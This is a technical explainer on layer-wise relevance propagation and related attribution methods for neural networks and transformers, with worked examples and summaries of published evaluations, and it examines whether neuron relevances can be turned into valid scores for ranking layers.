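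A block's branch relevance is the total relevance of all routes that cross it. Adding the branch relevances of both blocks therefore counts the route through both twice and leaves out the route around both. Here the double counting and the omission cancel, so the sum equals the output. With a third block of the same kind, the output is 8 and each block has a branch relevance of 4, for a sum of 12. With 32 blocks, the sum would be 16 times the output. Real blocks usually change their input less than this, but even if each of 32 blocks added only 5%, the sum would be about 1.5 times the output. Branch relevances can rank blocks, but they are not percentages of the prediction.

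Direct contributions always sum to the output, because each route counts once, towards the last block it crosses. But this way of counting is biased towards late blocks. In the network with three blocks, the direct contributions are 1 for the input and 1, 2 and 4 for the blocks, although all three blocks do the same thing and removing any one of them halves the output.

Relevance propagation gives the direct contributions if the relevance that enters a block is not passed back to the block's input. The second block then receives 2 of the 4, which leaves 2 at h₁, and the first block receives half of that. The result is 1, 1 and 2.

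Branch relevance also depends on how the layers are grouped. A transformer block normally has two residual connections, one around the attention layer and one around the fully connected network. If the two copying blocks were the two halves of a single transformer block, each half would have a branch relevance of 2. The whole block adds 3 to its input of 1, so its branch relevance is 3, and removing it would lower the output by the same amount. Adding the relevances of the halves would give 4, which overstates the block's relevance.

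### Attention and layer normalisation

The basic rules can handle everything in the copying blocks, but not everything in transformer blocks. An attention layer computes three lists of numbers from the activations at each position in the text: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one position's query by another position's key gives a score for how much the first should draw on the second. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The layer's output at a position is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its attention weight. Most attention layers run several of these calculations, called heads, side by side.

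Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. Unlike batch normalisation, it computes these numbers separately for every input, so one cannot merge it into a neighbouring layer. The Llama models use a variant, RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean.

People applied LRP to transformers before they had rules suited to these steps. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), for example, used LRP to score individual heads and stopped the backward pass at the layer whose heads it compared.

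In a ReLU network, activation times gradient is equivalent to LRP-0. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) analyses the errors that arise from using it throughout a transformer. For a product such as weight × value, input times gradient assigns the product's full relevance to each of the two inputs, so together they receive twice what they should. For an attention head as a whole, the error depends on how the attention scores vary together with the tokens' contents.

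Normalisation has the opposite problem. For inputs x and outputs y, Ali and colleagues show that

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = (1 − Var(x) / (ε + Var(x))) × Σᵢ R(yᵢ)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε at 10⁻⁶, about a millionth of the relevance survives. The reason is that doubling all the inputs leaves the normalised outputs practically unchanged. The sum of inputs times gradients measures the effect of exactly that kind of change, so it comes out close to zero.

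Where the collapse happens depends on where the model normalises. GPT-2 and Llama normalise at the start of each block's own computation, so relevance can enter a block from above, but the total that comes out below is almost zero. This is the case in the copying example where relevance stops inside the blocks. BERT, an older language model, normalises after adding the block's output to the residual connection, so the collapse would also affect the relevance on that connection.

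Ali and colleagues fix both problems by treating some numbers as constants during the backward pass:

- The attention weights become fixed weights of a linear layer, and all the relevance of weight × value goes to the value.
- The standard deviation becomes a fixed number, so normalisation is linear as well.

This takes only a few changes in code. The software has to treat these numbers as constants when it computes gradients, and multiplying each activation by its gradient then gives the LRP relevances. Ali and colleagues compared the output score with the sum of the input relevances on two models. The new rules brought the sums much closer to the output scores, and they attributed the small remaining differences to biases. On one of the models, plain gradient times input gave sums that were almost anticorrelated with the output.

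They also tested the rules on nine datasets by starting from an empty input, adding the most relevant parts first, and recording how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. The two rules together did best on all nine. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the score was 0.847 for gradient times input, 0.855 with only the attention rule, 0.907 with only the normalisation rule and 0.908 with both. Random order scored 0.664. Most of the improvement on SST-2 therefore came from the normalisation rule. On IMDB, another set of film reviews, the attention rule alone made the score slightly worse.

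### AttnLRP

Holding the attention weights constant can make a ranking understate a layer's importance. Queries and keys get no relevance because they influence the output only through these weights. An earlier block might only help determine which positions a later attention layer attends to. Its branch relevance would then be zero, even if the block were essential to the answer.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extend the rules so that relevance can also flow to queries and keys. The backward pass starts from the logit of the predicted token and handles each kind of step as follows:

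1. **Linear layers.** These use the epsilon rule. In vision transformers, whose gradients are noisier, they use the gamma rule. Residual additions are linear too, so the proportional split applies.
2. **Activation functions.** Relevance passes through unchanged, as it does for a ReLU.
3. **Weights times values.** The output is a sum of products. The epsilon rule divides relevance among the products, and each product then gives half to the attention weight and half to the value.
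4. **Softmax.** If score i is xᵢ, its attention weight is sᵢ and that weight has relevance Rᵢ, the score receives xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × Σⱼ Rⱼ).
5. **Queries times keys.** This is another sum of products, so step 3 applies again, and the relevance continues into the layers that computed the queries and keys.
6. **Normalisation.** Each input receives the relevance of its own output.

Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split in step 3 in two ways, one of which uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint payoff among players. The normalisation rule follows from a Taylor expansion around zero and is similar to treating the standard deviation as a constant.

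As an example of the softmax rule, suppose a position attends to two tokens with scores of 1.1 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The tokens' values are 4 and 0, so the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3. Let its relevance also be 3. If the attention weights are treated as constants, all 3 goes to the first token's value. AttnLRP instead splits the relevance equally between that value and its attention weight, giving 1.5 to each. The softmax rule then assigns the first token's score 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5) = 0.41. The other score is 0 and receives nothing, so the remaining 1.09 is lost.

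Now suppose both values are 4. The output is 4 however the attention is divided, so the scores should not matter. Under the rule, the two attention weights get 1.5 and 0.5, and the first score gets 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2) = 0, as it should. But 2 of the 4 units of relevance have then leaked.

Achtibat and colleagues accept this leakage deliberately. Softmax over N scores gives weights of 1/N even when every score is zero. They compare this to a built-in bias, and they let that bias absorb its share of the relevance. Alternative rules that conserve relevance can assign some of it to a score of zero, and the next step down then divides by that zero, or by a tiny stabilising number in its place. When Achtibat and colleagues tried two such rules on a question about Mount Everest, the relevances reached about 10¹⁵ in magnitude, while AttnLRP and the rules of Ali and colleagues kept them between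 −4 and 4.

The leakage makes blocks harder to compare. Relevance that passes through attention layers loses a part that depends on the input, while relevance that stays on the residual connections avoids this loss. A low branch relevance near the bottom of a model can therefore partly reflect losses higher up. Both approaches may also share a further loss. According to *Revisiting LRP*, existing versions of LRP for transformers overlook positional encoding, the part of the model that represents word order, and this also breaks conservation.

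The equal split also differs from the effect of removing a factor. In the case with values of 4 and 0, setting either the first attention weight or the first value to zero takes the output from 3 to 0, yet each factor gets only half the credit for the product. Giving both full credit would again count the product twice.

Achtibat and colleagues tested the method mainly on input tokens. For the first three columns below, they replaced tokens or image parts in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves. The last two columns show how often the most relevant token was in the correct answer when the models answered questions about a passage.

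| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | Llama 2 7B, IMDB | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Constant attention weights, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Constant attention weights, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

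AttnLRP did best in every column, but for different reasons. On the vision transformer, nearly all of the gain came from the gamma rule, which works almost as well when the attention weights are treated as constant. The gap between the two treatments of attention was largest on Mixtral. Each block of this model uses a softmax to choose among several fully connected networks, so the rules differ at more steps.

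Achtibat and colleagues also suggest using the relevance of hidden neurons to rank neurons and layers. They tried this on Phi-1.5, a small language model, with the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which the model continued with "Arctic". Apart from the first three layers, the most relevant neurons in the fully connected networks were mostly in the middle of the model. One of them, in layer 17, responded to texts about cold. The researchers switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron in layer 18, the most relevant one for a prompt about sweets. The model then placed ice bears in a candy store. This is good evidence that relevance can be used to find neurons worth manipulating. It is weaker evidence about what the neuron for cold contributed, since amplifying the other neuron may have caused most of the change. A single prompt is also weak evidence about the importance of layers.

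In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) apply AttnLRP to models that answer questions about images and sound. They add up the relevance of the image or audio tokens, compare it with that of the text tokens, and adjust the keys and values while the model is answering so that more relevance falls on the image or sound. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy from 79.8% to 87.9% on questions about whether an object is in a picture. The result supports relevance as a guide to which inputs a model relies on, but it doesn't show which layers matter, because the adjustments reach every layer at once.

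### How the methods compare on language models

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras and colleagues compared AttnLRP with the rules of Ali and colleagues and with ALTI-Logit. ALTI-Logit writes the logit as a sum of the direct contributions that each attention layer and each fully connected network makes at the last position. It then traces the attention contributions back to the input tokens, but not those of the fully connected networks. Applied to whole blocks, this decomposition gives the 1, 1 and 2 of the copying example, while the LRP methods give the 2 and 2.

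The test used about 28,500 sentences from Wikipedia in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. At least one noun of the opposite number always came between the subject and the verb, as in "the dogs near the barn bark". Arras and colleagues explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, using only sentences for which the model chose the correct verb. A good explanation should assign high relevance to the subject, so the table gives the share of sentences in which the subject was among the two most relevant tokens.

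| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient alone | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
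| Random | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

No method was best on every model. AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama, and ALTI-Logit on GPT-2, where the simpler version of LRP also beat AttnLRP. On BERT base, the plain gradient tied with AttnLRP. The ranking also depends on the measure. On both GPT-2 models, LRP with constant attention weights put a slightly larger fraction of its positive relevance on the subject than ALTI-Logit did. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the order changes between model families with such similar components.

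The benchmark assumes that a model that picks the right verb does so by using the subject, which seems reasonable for this task. Hidden layers have no comparable right answer, and Arras and colleagues did not test them. The table also doesn't show whether branch relevance or direct contribution is the better layer score, because the methods also differ in how they trace relevance back to tokens. Someone ranking layers can still conclude from it that a rule that works well on one family of models may not be the best for another, and that unmodified gradient times input is a poor choice for all of them.

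Arras and colleagues also made AttnLRP easier to compute. To divide a product's relevance equally between its factors, their program replaces the product z with ½z + ½z and treats one of the halves as a constant. This halves the gradient for each factor without changing the model's output. With similar changes to the other nonlinear steps, multiplying any activation by its gradient gives its AttnLRP relevance. The program ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software. Branch relevance can also be computed easily by saving each block's output, multiplying it by its gradient in the modified network, and adding up the products.

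### Reading depth from relevance

Some uses of layer-wise relevance don't need the branches. In a transformer, conservation applies to the total over all token positions, so the relevance of a single position can rise or fall from layer to layer. At the top of a model that predicts the next word, all the relevance is at the last position. Further down, attention layers pass it back to the earlier positions they took information from.

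Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval*, use AttnLRP to estimate how far up a model each part of a prompt still matters. They compute each token's relevance at every layer below the last, which makes 31 layers for Llama 3.1 8B. A token's Major Relevance Depth is the first layer, counting from the bottom, by which it has accumulated 95% of its relevance. If a token had relevances of 4, 4, 2, 0 and 0 in five successive layers, the running totals would be 4, 8, 10, 10 and 10, and its depth would be 3. A token with the same relevance in all 31 layers would have a depth of 30.

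The models Gao and colleagues studied answered questions about an English passage by copying out the relevant words. Each question was in one of 12 languages. For each prompt, they took the depth of the deepest token in the question and of the deepest token in the passage, then averaged each over prompts. In every language, the average depth was clearly lower for the question, at roughly 0.4 of the way up the model, than for the passage, at roughly 0.7. They conclude that the models first encode the question and then find the answer in the passage.

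The depths varied less across languages for questions the model answered well in every language than for questions it answered much better in English. This pattern was weaker in the older Llama 2 7B, and it did not depend on where the instructions appeared in the prompt. Gao and colleagues found similar turning points when they compared the model's activations for the same question in different languages, a check that does not use relevance.

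Taking the maximum over tokens may exaggerate the gap. A passage has many more tokens than a question, and the maximum of a larger group tends to be higher, so the passage could be measured as deeper even if its typical token is not. Averaging over tokens, or sampling the same number from each part, would show how much of the difference remains. The 95% threshold works best if relevances are never negative, because otherwise a running total can pass the threshold and then fall back below it.

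Major Relevance Depth also measures something narrower than a ranking of layers does: the depth at which a token's position stops affecting the output, usually because later positions have already received the information they use from it. The layers just below that depth need not be the ones that contributed most to the output, and two blocks with very different branch relevances can lie at the same depth for every token in the prompt.

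## How to turn neuron relevances into a score for a layer

LRP gives one number to each neuron, but a ranking of layers needs one number per layer. Adding up the relevances in each layer gives such a number. If two neurons contributed 5 and −2 to the output score, together they contributed 3. But in a plain network, where each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, this sum does not distinguish between layers.

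### Why the signed total cannot rank layers

The argument has three premises:

1. A layer's score is the sum of its neurons' relevances, with their signs.
2. The propagation rule conserves relevance, so each neuron passes down exactly as much as it received.
3. The network is a plain chain, so all the relevance has to pass through every layer.

Every layer's score therefore equals the output score. In the small network worked through earlier, which had an output of 3, LRP-0 gave relevances of 0 and 3 in the first hidden layer and 5 and −2 in the second, so both layers total 3.

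This tie is correct in one sense. Setting the first hidden layer's activations to zero reduces the output from 3 to 0, and so does setting the second layer's to zero. In any plain ReLU network without biases, zeroing any hidden layer removes the whole score, so it is reasonable to credit each layer with all of it.

In real networks, the layers' totals differ because of leakage. If some relevance is lost at every step back towards the input, ranking by total lists the layers from last to first, regardless of what they compute. The order is not always this regular, because biases can also add relevance. But a ranking by signed total still reflects only the relevance that biases and stabilising terms absorbed or added between layers.

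Captum, an open-source library from Meta that includes LRP, can report this leakage. It returns the neuron relevances for one or more layers and, on request, the gap between their total and the output. It does not compute a layer score, so users have to choose one. According to its documentation, the attributions sum to 1, but the code multiplies them by the output score. By default, the relevances are those of a layer's outputs, but users can request those of its inputs instead. For the second hidden layer of the example, the default returns 5 and −2, while the input setting returns 0 and 3, which are the relevances of the layer below.

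### Scores that depend on more than the total

A ranking that reflects more than leakage needs a score that can differ between layers with the same total. Writing Rⱼ for the relevance of neuron j and n for the number of neurons in the layer, the main candidates are:

- **Absolute total:** Σⱼ|Rⱼ|, the sum without the signs.
- **Mean per neuron:** Σⱼ|Rⱼ| / n.
- **Euclidean norm:** √(Σⱼ Rⱼ²), which gives large relevances extra weight.
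- **Largest value:** the largest |Rⱼ| in the layer.
- **Effective number of neurons:** (Σⱼ|Rⱼ|)² / Σⱼ Rⱼ², which measures concentration. It is 1 if a single neuron has all the relevance and n if every neuron has the same amount.

The table gives each score for the two hidden layers of the example.

| Score | LRP-0, first layer | LRP-0, second layer | Positive-only, first layer | Positive-only, second layer |
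|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed total | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Absolute total | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean per neuron | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Euclidean norm | 3 | 5.39 | 2.47 | 3 |
| Largest value | 3 | 5 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Effective number of neurons | 1 | 1.69 | 1.47 | 1 |

Under LRP-0, the absolute total puts the second layer well ahead, at 7 to 3. To see where the gap comes from, let P be the sum of a layer's positive relevances and N the size of its negative ones. Conservation fixes P − N at the output score. If that score is positive, the absolute total is

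P + N = output score + 2N

The absolute total is 3 + 2 × 2 = 7 for the second layer and 3 + 0 = 3 for the first. So when no relevance leaks, the absolute total ranks layers by how much of their relevance counts against the output. The first layer has no negative relevance because the 4 and −4 that its first neuron received from the two neurons above cancelled. This cancellation accounts for the entire gap between 7 and 3. Zeroing either layer reduces the output to 0, so the gap does not reflect any difference in the effect of zeroing them.

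The positive-only rule produces no negative relevance when it starts from a positive score. N is then zero everywhere and both absolute totals are 3, so they no longer rank the layers. The mean per neuron is the output score divided by n, so it ranks layers only by width, with narrow layers first. In VGG-16, with the usual input of 224 × 224 pixels, the first convolutional layer has about 3.2 million neurons and the last hidden layer has 4,096, so the mean would be 784 times as high in the last hidden layer for every image.

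The Euclidean norm equals the absolute total divided by the square root of the effective number of neurons, so it combines two of the other scores. A layer can have a high norm because it contains a lot of opposing relevance or because a few neurons have most of the relevance. Under the positive-only rule, only the second cause is possible. The largest value can be high for much the same reasons.

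Concentration is the only candidate that measures something clearly different: how few neurons account for most of the relevance. But the ranking it gives depends on the propagation rule. LRP-0 gives all the relevance in the first layer to one neuron, so that layer is more concentrated than the second. The ranking reverses under the positive-only rule, which gives all the relevance in the second layer to one neuron.

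The choice of unit can also change how the layers rank, even when the rule, network and formula stay the same. In a convolutional network, people often add up relevance over all the positions where the network applies a filter (one set of weights) and treat the resulting channel as a single unit. If a channel has a relevance of 4 at one position and −3 at another, it adds 7 to the absolute total when the units are neurons but only 1 when they are channels.

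### How relevance magnitudes change with depth

The amount of opposing relevance in a layer can grow simply because the layer is far from the output. So even if the absolute total tracks opposing relevance, a high total doesn't necessarily mean that the layer does something distinctive, such as weighing evidence for and against a class.

Under the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron with a relevance of 1 can send down messages of 2 and −1, whose absolute values add up to 3. The sum of absolute relevances can therefore triple with each step down, reaching 27 times the output score after three steps and about 43 million times after 16.

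In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan prove limits of this kind. For a starting value of 1, they show that t steps below the output

- the positive relevances add up to at most 2ᵗ⁻¹(1 + β)ᵗ, and
- the negative relevances add up to no less than −2ᵗ⁻¹β(1 + β)ᵗ⁻¹.

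With β = 1 and three steps, the limits are 32 and −16, which allow an absolute total of 48. This limit is looser than the figure of 27, but it also grows exponentially with distance from the output and does not depend on the size of the weights or the width of the layers. When β = 0, the rule is positive-only and the limit on the total stays at 1 at every depth.

These limits are worst cases, and actual totals are usually much smaller because messages of opposite sign cancel when they reach the same neuron. The limits can't be used to predict which layer of a particular network will have the larger absolute total. But a high total near the input is weak evidence of importance, because the rule allows much larger totals there.

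The gamma rule can have a much tighter limit on this growth. If each neuron's negative contributions add up to less than √γ times its positive ones, as Binder and colleagues assume, the absolute total can grow by a factor of at most 1.22 per step with γ = 100, and 1.07 with γ = 1,000. They did not check whether this assumption held in their experiments. LRP-0 has no general limit. For example, contributions of 10 and −9 turn a relevance of 1 into messages with an absolute total of 19.

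The settings that allow the largest differences in absolute totals also tend to produce worse explanations. Binder and colleagues removed pixels from 1,000 ImageNet images, starting with the most relevant, and recorded how quickly the network's score fell. On all three networks they tried, the explanations became less accurate when β was too high or γ too low. Their example heatmaps for a small vision transformer show γ = 10 as too low and γ = 1,000 as appropriate. Someone who picks a rule for the quality of its heatmaps may therefore end up close to the positive-only rule, where the absolute total is almost useless for ranking layers.

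A different problem with the Euclidean norm is that it depends on the layer's width. A total relevance of 1 spread evenly over 100 neurons has a norm of 0.1, and over 10,000 neurons it has a norm of 0.01. Binder and colleagues analyse this by treating each step of the backward pass as a matrix and asking how much it can stretch the vector of relevances. For a conserving rule that passes relevance from R neurons to S neurons, their argument shows that the largest stretch factor (singular value) is at least √(R/S). They state that √(R/S) is itself a singular value, but this is not always true. If a single neuron passes all its relevance to the first of its two inputs, the only nonzero singular value is 1, whereas √(1/2) is about 0.71. For the positive-only rule, the largest factor is at most √R. Both limits depend on how many neurons the layers have, so norms from layers of different widths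 are not on a common scale.

### Edits that leave the function unchanged

A good way to test a layer score is to change the network without changing what it computes. The idea comes from implementation invariance, an axiom that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It requires an attribution method to give identical attributions for functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks whose outputs are equal for every input. Gradients satisfy the axiom because the chain rule gives the same derivative whichever intermediate steps the network takes. LRP generally does not, because it replaces derivatives with ratios that do not obey the chain rule. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns that when a method violates the axiom, its attributions may carry information about the architecture.

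For example, take two networks that receive the same non-negative inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. The first outputs x₁. The second computes x₁ + x₂ in one hidden neuron and x₂ in another, then subtracts x₂ from the sum, so it also outputs x₁. The positive-only rule gives x₂ a relevance of 0 in the first network. In the second, it assigns all the relevance to the neuron that computes the sum, so x₂ receives two thirds of the output score.

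The rules for transformers have the same weakness. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, to get 24. AttnLRP divides a product's relevance equally between its two factors, so a network that computes (2 × 3) × 4 gives the inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while one that computes 2 × (3 × 4) gives them 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24 in both networks. The researchers also built two equivalent attention networks without softmax that differed only in the order of their matrix multiplications. The correlation between the two networks' AttnLRP scores was 0.79, compared with 1.0 for the effects of removing inputs.

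LRP-0 passes this test for the inputs of a ReLU network, since it equals gradient times input. Hidden layers are harder to judge because equivalent networks can have different hidden layers, and even different numbers of them, so we can't require all their layer scores to match. But it seems fair to require that a layer's rank stay the same when rearranging the layer adds nothing to what it computes.

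The second hidden layer of the example has activations of 5 and 2 and outgoing weights of 1 and −1. Here are three ways to change it that leave the output the same for every input:

- **Duplicate:** add a copy of each neuron and halve all the outgoing weights.
- **Pad:** add two neurons with outgoing weights of zero.
- **Split:** replace the first neuron with two copies whose outgoing weights are 3 and −2, which still add up to 1.

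Under LRP-0, duplicating gives relevances of 2.5, 2.5, −1 and −1. Padding gives 5, −2, 0 and 0, and splitting gives 15, −10 and −2.

| Score of the second layer | Original | Duplicated | Padded | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed total | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Absolute total | 7 | 7 | 7 | 27 |
| Mean per neuron | 3.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 9 |
| Euclidean norm | 5.39 | 3.81 | 5.39 | 18.14 |
| Largest value | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 |
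| Effective number of neurons | 1.69 | 3.38 | 1.69 | 2.22 |

The relevances in the first hidden layer stay at 0 and 3 throughout, so duplicating each neuron in the second layer is enough to reverse the ranking by largest value. With four copies of each neuron instead of two, the second layer also has a lower mean per neuron (0.875 versus 1.5) and a lower Euclidean norm (2.69 versus 3).

Dividing the effective number of neurons by the width of the layer would keep duplication from changing it, because both double, but padding would then change it. Duplication and padding don't change the absolute total, but splitting a neuron can.

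Only the signed total passes all three tests, and this is unavoidable. Suppose a score depends only on the list of relevances in a layer and never changes when a neuron is split. Splitting can turn a neuron with a relevance of 3 into two neurons with relevances of 5 and −2, so a layer with relevances of 5 and −2 must get the same score as a layer with a single relevance of 3. By the same reasoning, any two layers with equal totals must get the same score. Under a conserving rule, all the layers of a plain network have equal totals, so a score based on relevances alone cannot both rank them and stay the same when neurons are split.

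An important advantage of relevance under LRP-0 is that rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change it. Doubling the weights and bias into the neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged but doubles the neuron's activation, so any layer score based on the size of activations changes. The neuron's relevance stays the same because its contributions to the next layer do.

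None of the scores can detect a layer that only copies its input. A copy of the second hidden layer, placed just before the output, ties with the original on every score, so someone choosing the top two layers by absolute total would get the same numbers twice.

With the epsilon rule, the copy also changes the relevances in the layer below it. If ε is 0.25 and the copy's neurons still start with relevances of 5 and −2, they pass on 5/5.25 × 5 = 4.76 and 2/2.25 × (−2) = −1.78. The copy therefore reduces the original layer's absolute total from 7 to 6.54, even though it computes nothing new.

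### Conductance has the same constant total

One might suspect that a method that respects implementation invariance would also produce a better layer score. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extend such a method, Integrated Gradients, to hidden neurons. Integrated Gradients compares an input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image, and accumulates the gradient along the straight line between them. The conductance of a hidden neuron is the part of the result that flows through that neuron. If α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, the chain rule lets one write the conductance of neuron y as

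Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα

where F is the output. In other words, each small change in the neuron counts in proportion to its effect on the output at that point.

The conductances in any hidden layer add up to F(x) − F(x′). Dhamdhere and colleagues present this as an advantage because the conductances account for the entire change in the output. But equal totals also mean that the layers tie, as they do under LRP. In the small example, with a baseline of zero, the conductances are 0 and 3 in the first hidden layer and 5 and −2 in the second. These equal the LRP-0 relevances, as they would in any ReLU network without biases, because the gradient stays constant along the line from zero to the input.

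Saturation can make activation times gradient and conductance differ. Suppose a neuron doubles its input, and the output is the neuron's value capped at 1. As the input goes from 0 to 1, the neuron goes from 0 to 2, but the output stops rising halfway. The gradient is 0 when the input is 1, so activation times gradient scores the neuron 0. Its conductance is 1, the whole change in the output. Conductance describes the neuron's effect better, but every other layer in such a chain would also get 1.

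Conductance does seem to work for comparing smaller units, such as filters. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested it on an image network with 5,484 filters in its hidden layers. For each of 100 images, they disabled the filters with the highest conductance until the prediction changed. This took 3.7 filters on average, and more than ten for only three images. When they disabled each of the top filters separately, the drop in the logit had a correlation of 0.79 with the filter's conductance. Activation times gradient had a higher correlation, 0.92, but they argue that this test favours it because disabling a single filter is much like computing a gradient.

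### Normalising relevance across layers

*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit treatment of the constant total relevance across layers. It defines a walk as a path that takes one neuron from every layer between the input and the output. Each walk has a relevance, and these sum to 1. The relevance of a set of neurons within one layer is the sum of the relevances of the walks that pass through the set. Since every walk passes through every layer, each complete layer has a relevance of 1 by definition.

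To guarantee this, the method rescales the messages from each neuron so that they add up to that neuron's relevance. This removes leakage even under the epsilon rule. Dividing each layer's relevances by the layer's total would also make the totals equal, but neurons whose relevance had come down through leakier paths would still have too small a share.

Xiong and colleagues show why this matters using a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and updates a hidden state at each step. Only the input at step 80 of each 100-step sequence determined the correct answer, and the network learned to get every answer right. With normalisation, the input at step 80 received by far the most relevance. When they instead used the alpha-beta rule with α = 1.5 and β = 0, without normalising, the relevance of the hidden state grew by half at each step back in time. The relevances of the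 earliest inputs exploded, because going back from step 80 to the start multiplies relevance by about 1.5⁸⁰, or 10¹⁴. A rule that inflates relevance can distort comparisons across layers as badly as one that loses it.

The normalised scores make it possible to compare neurons in different layers, and also to measure what pairs of neurons do together. The joint relevance of two neurons in different layers is the relevance of all the walks that pass through both. For adjacent layers, it is just the message between them. To check such values, Xiong and colleagues calculate a joint contribution from ablations. For neurons A and B and an output f, it is

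f − f(without A) − f(without B) + f(without A and B)

The table shows both applied to the hidden neurons of the small example, with h for the first layer and g for the second. The total stays at 3 instead of 1 to keep the numbers familiar.

| Pair | Joint relevance | Joint contribution |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ and g₁ | 4 | 4 |
| h₁ and g₂ | −4 | −2 |
| h₂ and g₁ | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ and g₂ | 2 | 2 |

Three of the four agree. The other differs because removing h₁ would lower the total of g₂ to −2, which the ReLU replaces with 0. The table also shows that two of the largest flows in the network pass through h₁, which a score for the first layer misses because h₁ has a relevance of 0.

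The agreement is weaker on real networks. Xiong and colleagues tested a small network that recognises handwritten digits on its whole test set, and VGG-16 on 100 ImageNet images. For VGG-16, they used pairs of channels and pairs of clusters, which are larger groups of neurons. The table gives each method's correlation with the joint contributions.

| Method | Digits, pairs | Digits, triples | VGG-16, channels | VGG-16, clusters |
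|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.947 | 0.447 | 0.528 | 0.399 |
| Sum of separate relevances | 0.457 | 0.010 | <0.001 | 0.332 |
| Effect of removing the whole set | 0.196 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.344 |
| Sum of activations | 0.151 | 0.006 | <0.001 | 0.162 |

Joint relevance did best in every comparison, though the alternatives were simple and not designed to measure interactions. For ranking layers, the results are useful mainly as evidence that relevance can be traced along a route through several layers. Joint relevance still leaves the layers tied, because all of a neuron's walks cross every other layer, so its joint relevance with an entire other layer is just its own relevance.

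Xiong and colleagues also consider an additive version, in which each walk divides its relevance equally among its neurons. One can then add relevances from different layers, and the relevances of all the neurons in the network sum to 1. But every walk has one neuron in each layer, so every layer gets the same share. In the small example, each of the four layers, including input and output, gets a quarter. Inserting a copying layer would reduce this to a fifth.

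To fit a residual network into the framework, the paper adds virtual neurons that copy the values on the residual connection through each layer it skips. A layer then consists of a block's own neurons and these copies, and its total relevance is again 1. Branch relevance counts only the relevance that goes through the block, so it can vary from block to block even though every layer has the same total.

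### What a defender of layer scores can still claim

A defender of these scores could question whether a layer score should be invariant to implementation. The axiom makes sense for explaining a function in terms of its inputs, but pruning is about the implementation. If one network contains a copying layer and an equivalent network does not, the first has a layer that can be removed, and a useful pruning score should reflect this. However, the scores above respond to the wrong differences. Padding a layer with disconnected neurons lowers its mean relevance, but the copying layer scores as high as the layer it copies.

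Nobody splits neurons into contributions of 15 and −10 before ranking the layers of a trained network. The widths and weights are fixed, and a score might work well on particular networks despite having no general justification. Claiming that it does requires evidence from ablations or detectors. Anyone who makes this claim should be able to name the rule, the unit and the starting value, and show that the ranking holds under reasonable changes to them.

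Concentration is easier to interpret than the other scores, as long as the rule and the unit stay the same. If the effective number of neurons is 20 in one layer and 2,000 in another, a small set of neurons accounts for much more of the relevance in the first. One can test whether this matters by keeping only the 20 most relevant neurons in each layer and comparing the logits. If it does, the result would help someone who wants to read or store only part of a layer. However, a layer with concentrated relevance may still be unnecessary to the network.

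Another option is to rank filters from the whole network together and count how many of the top 100 are in each layer. The experiments with conductance and joint relevance give some support for comparing units across layers. The count would still depend on how many filters share a layer's relevance, because duplicating a filter gives each copy half the original's relevance and could push both out of the top 100.

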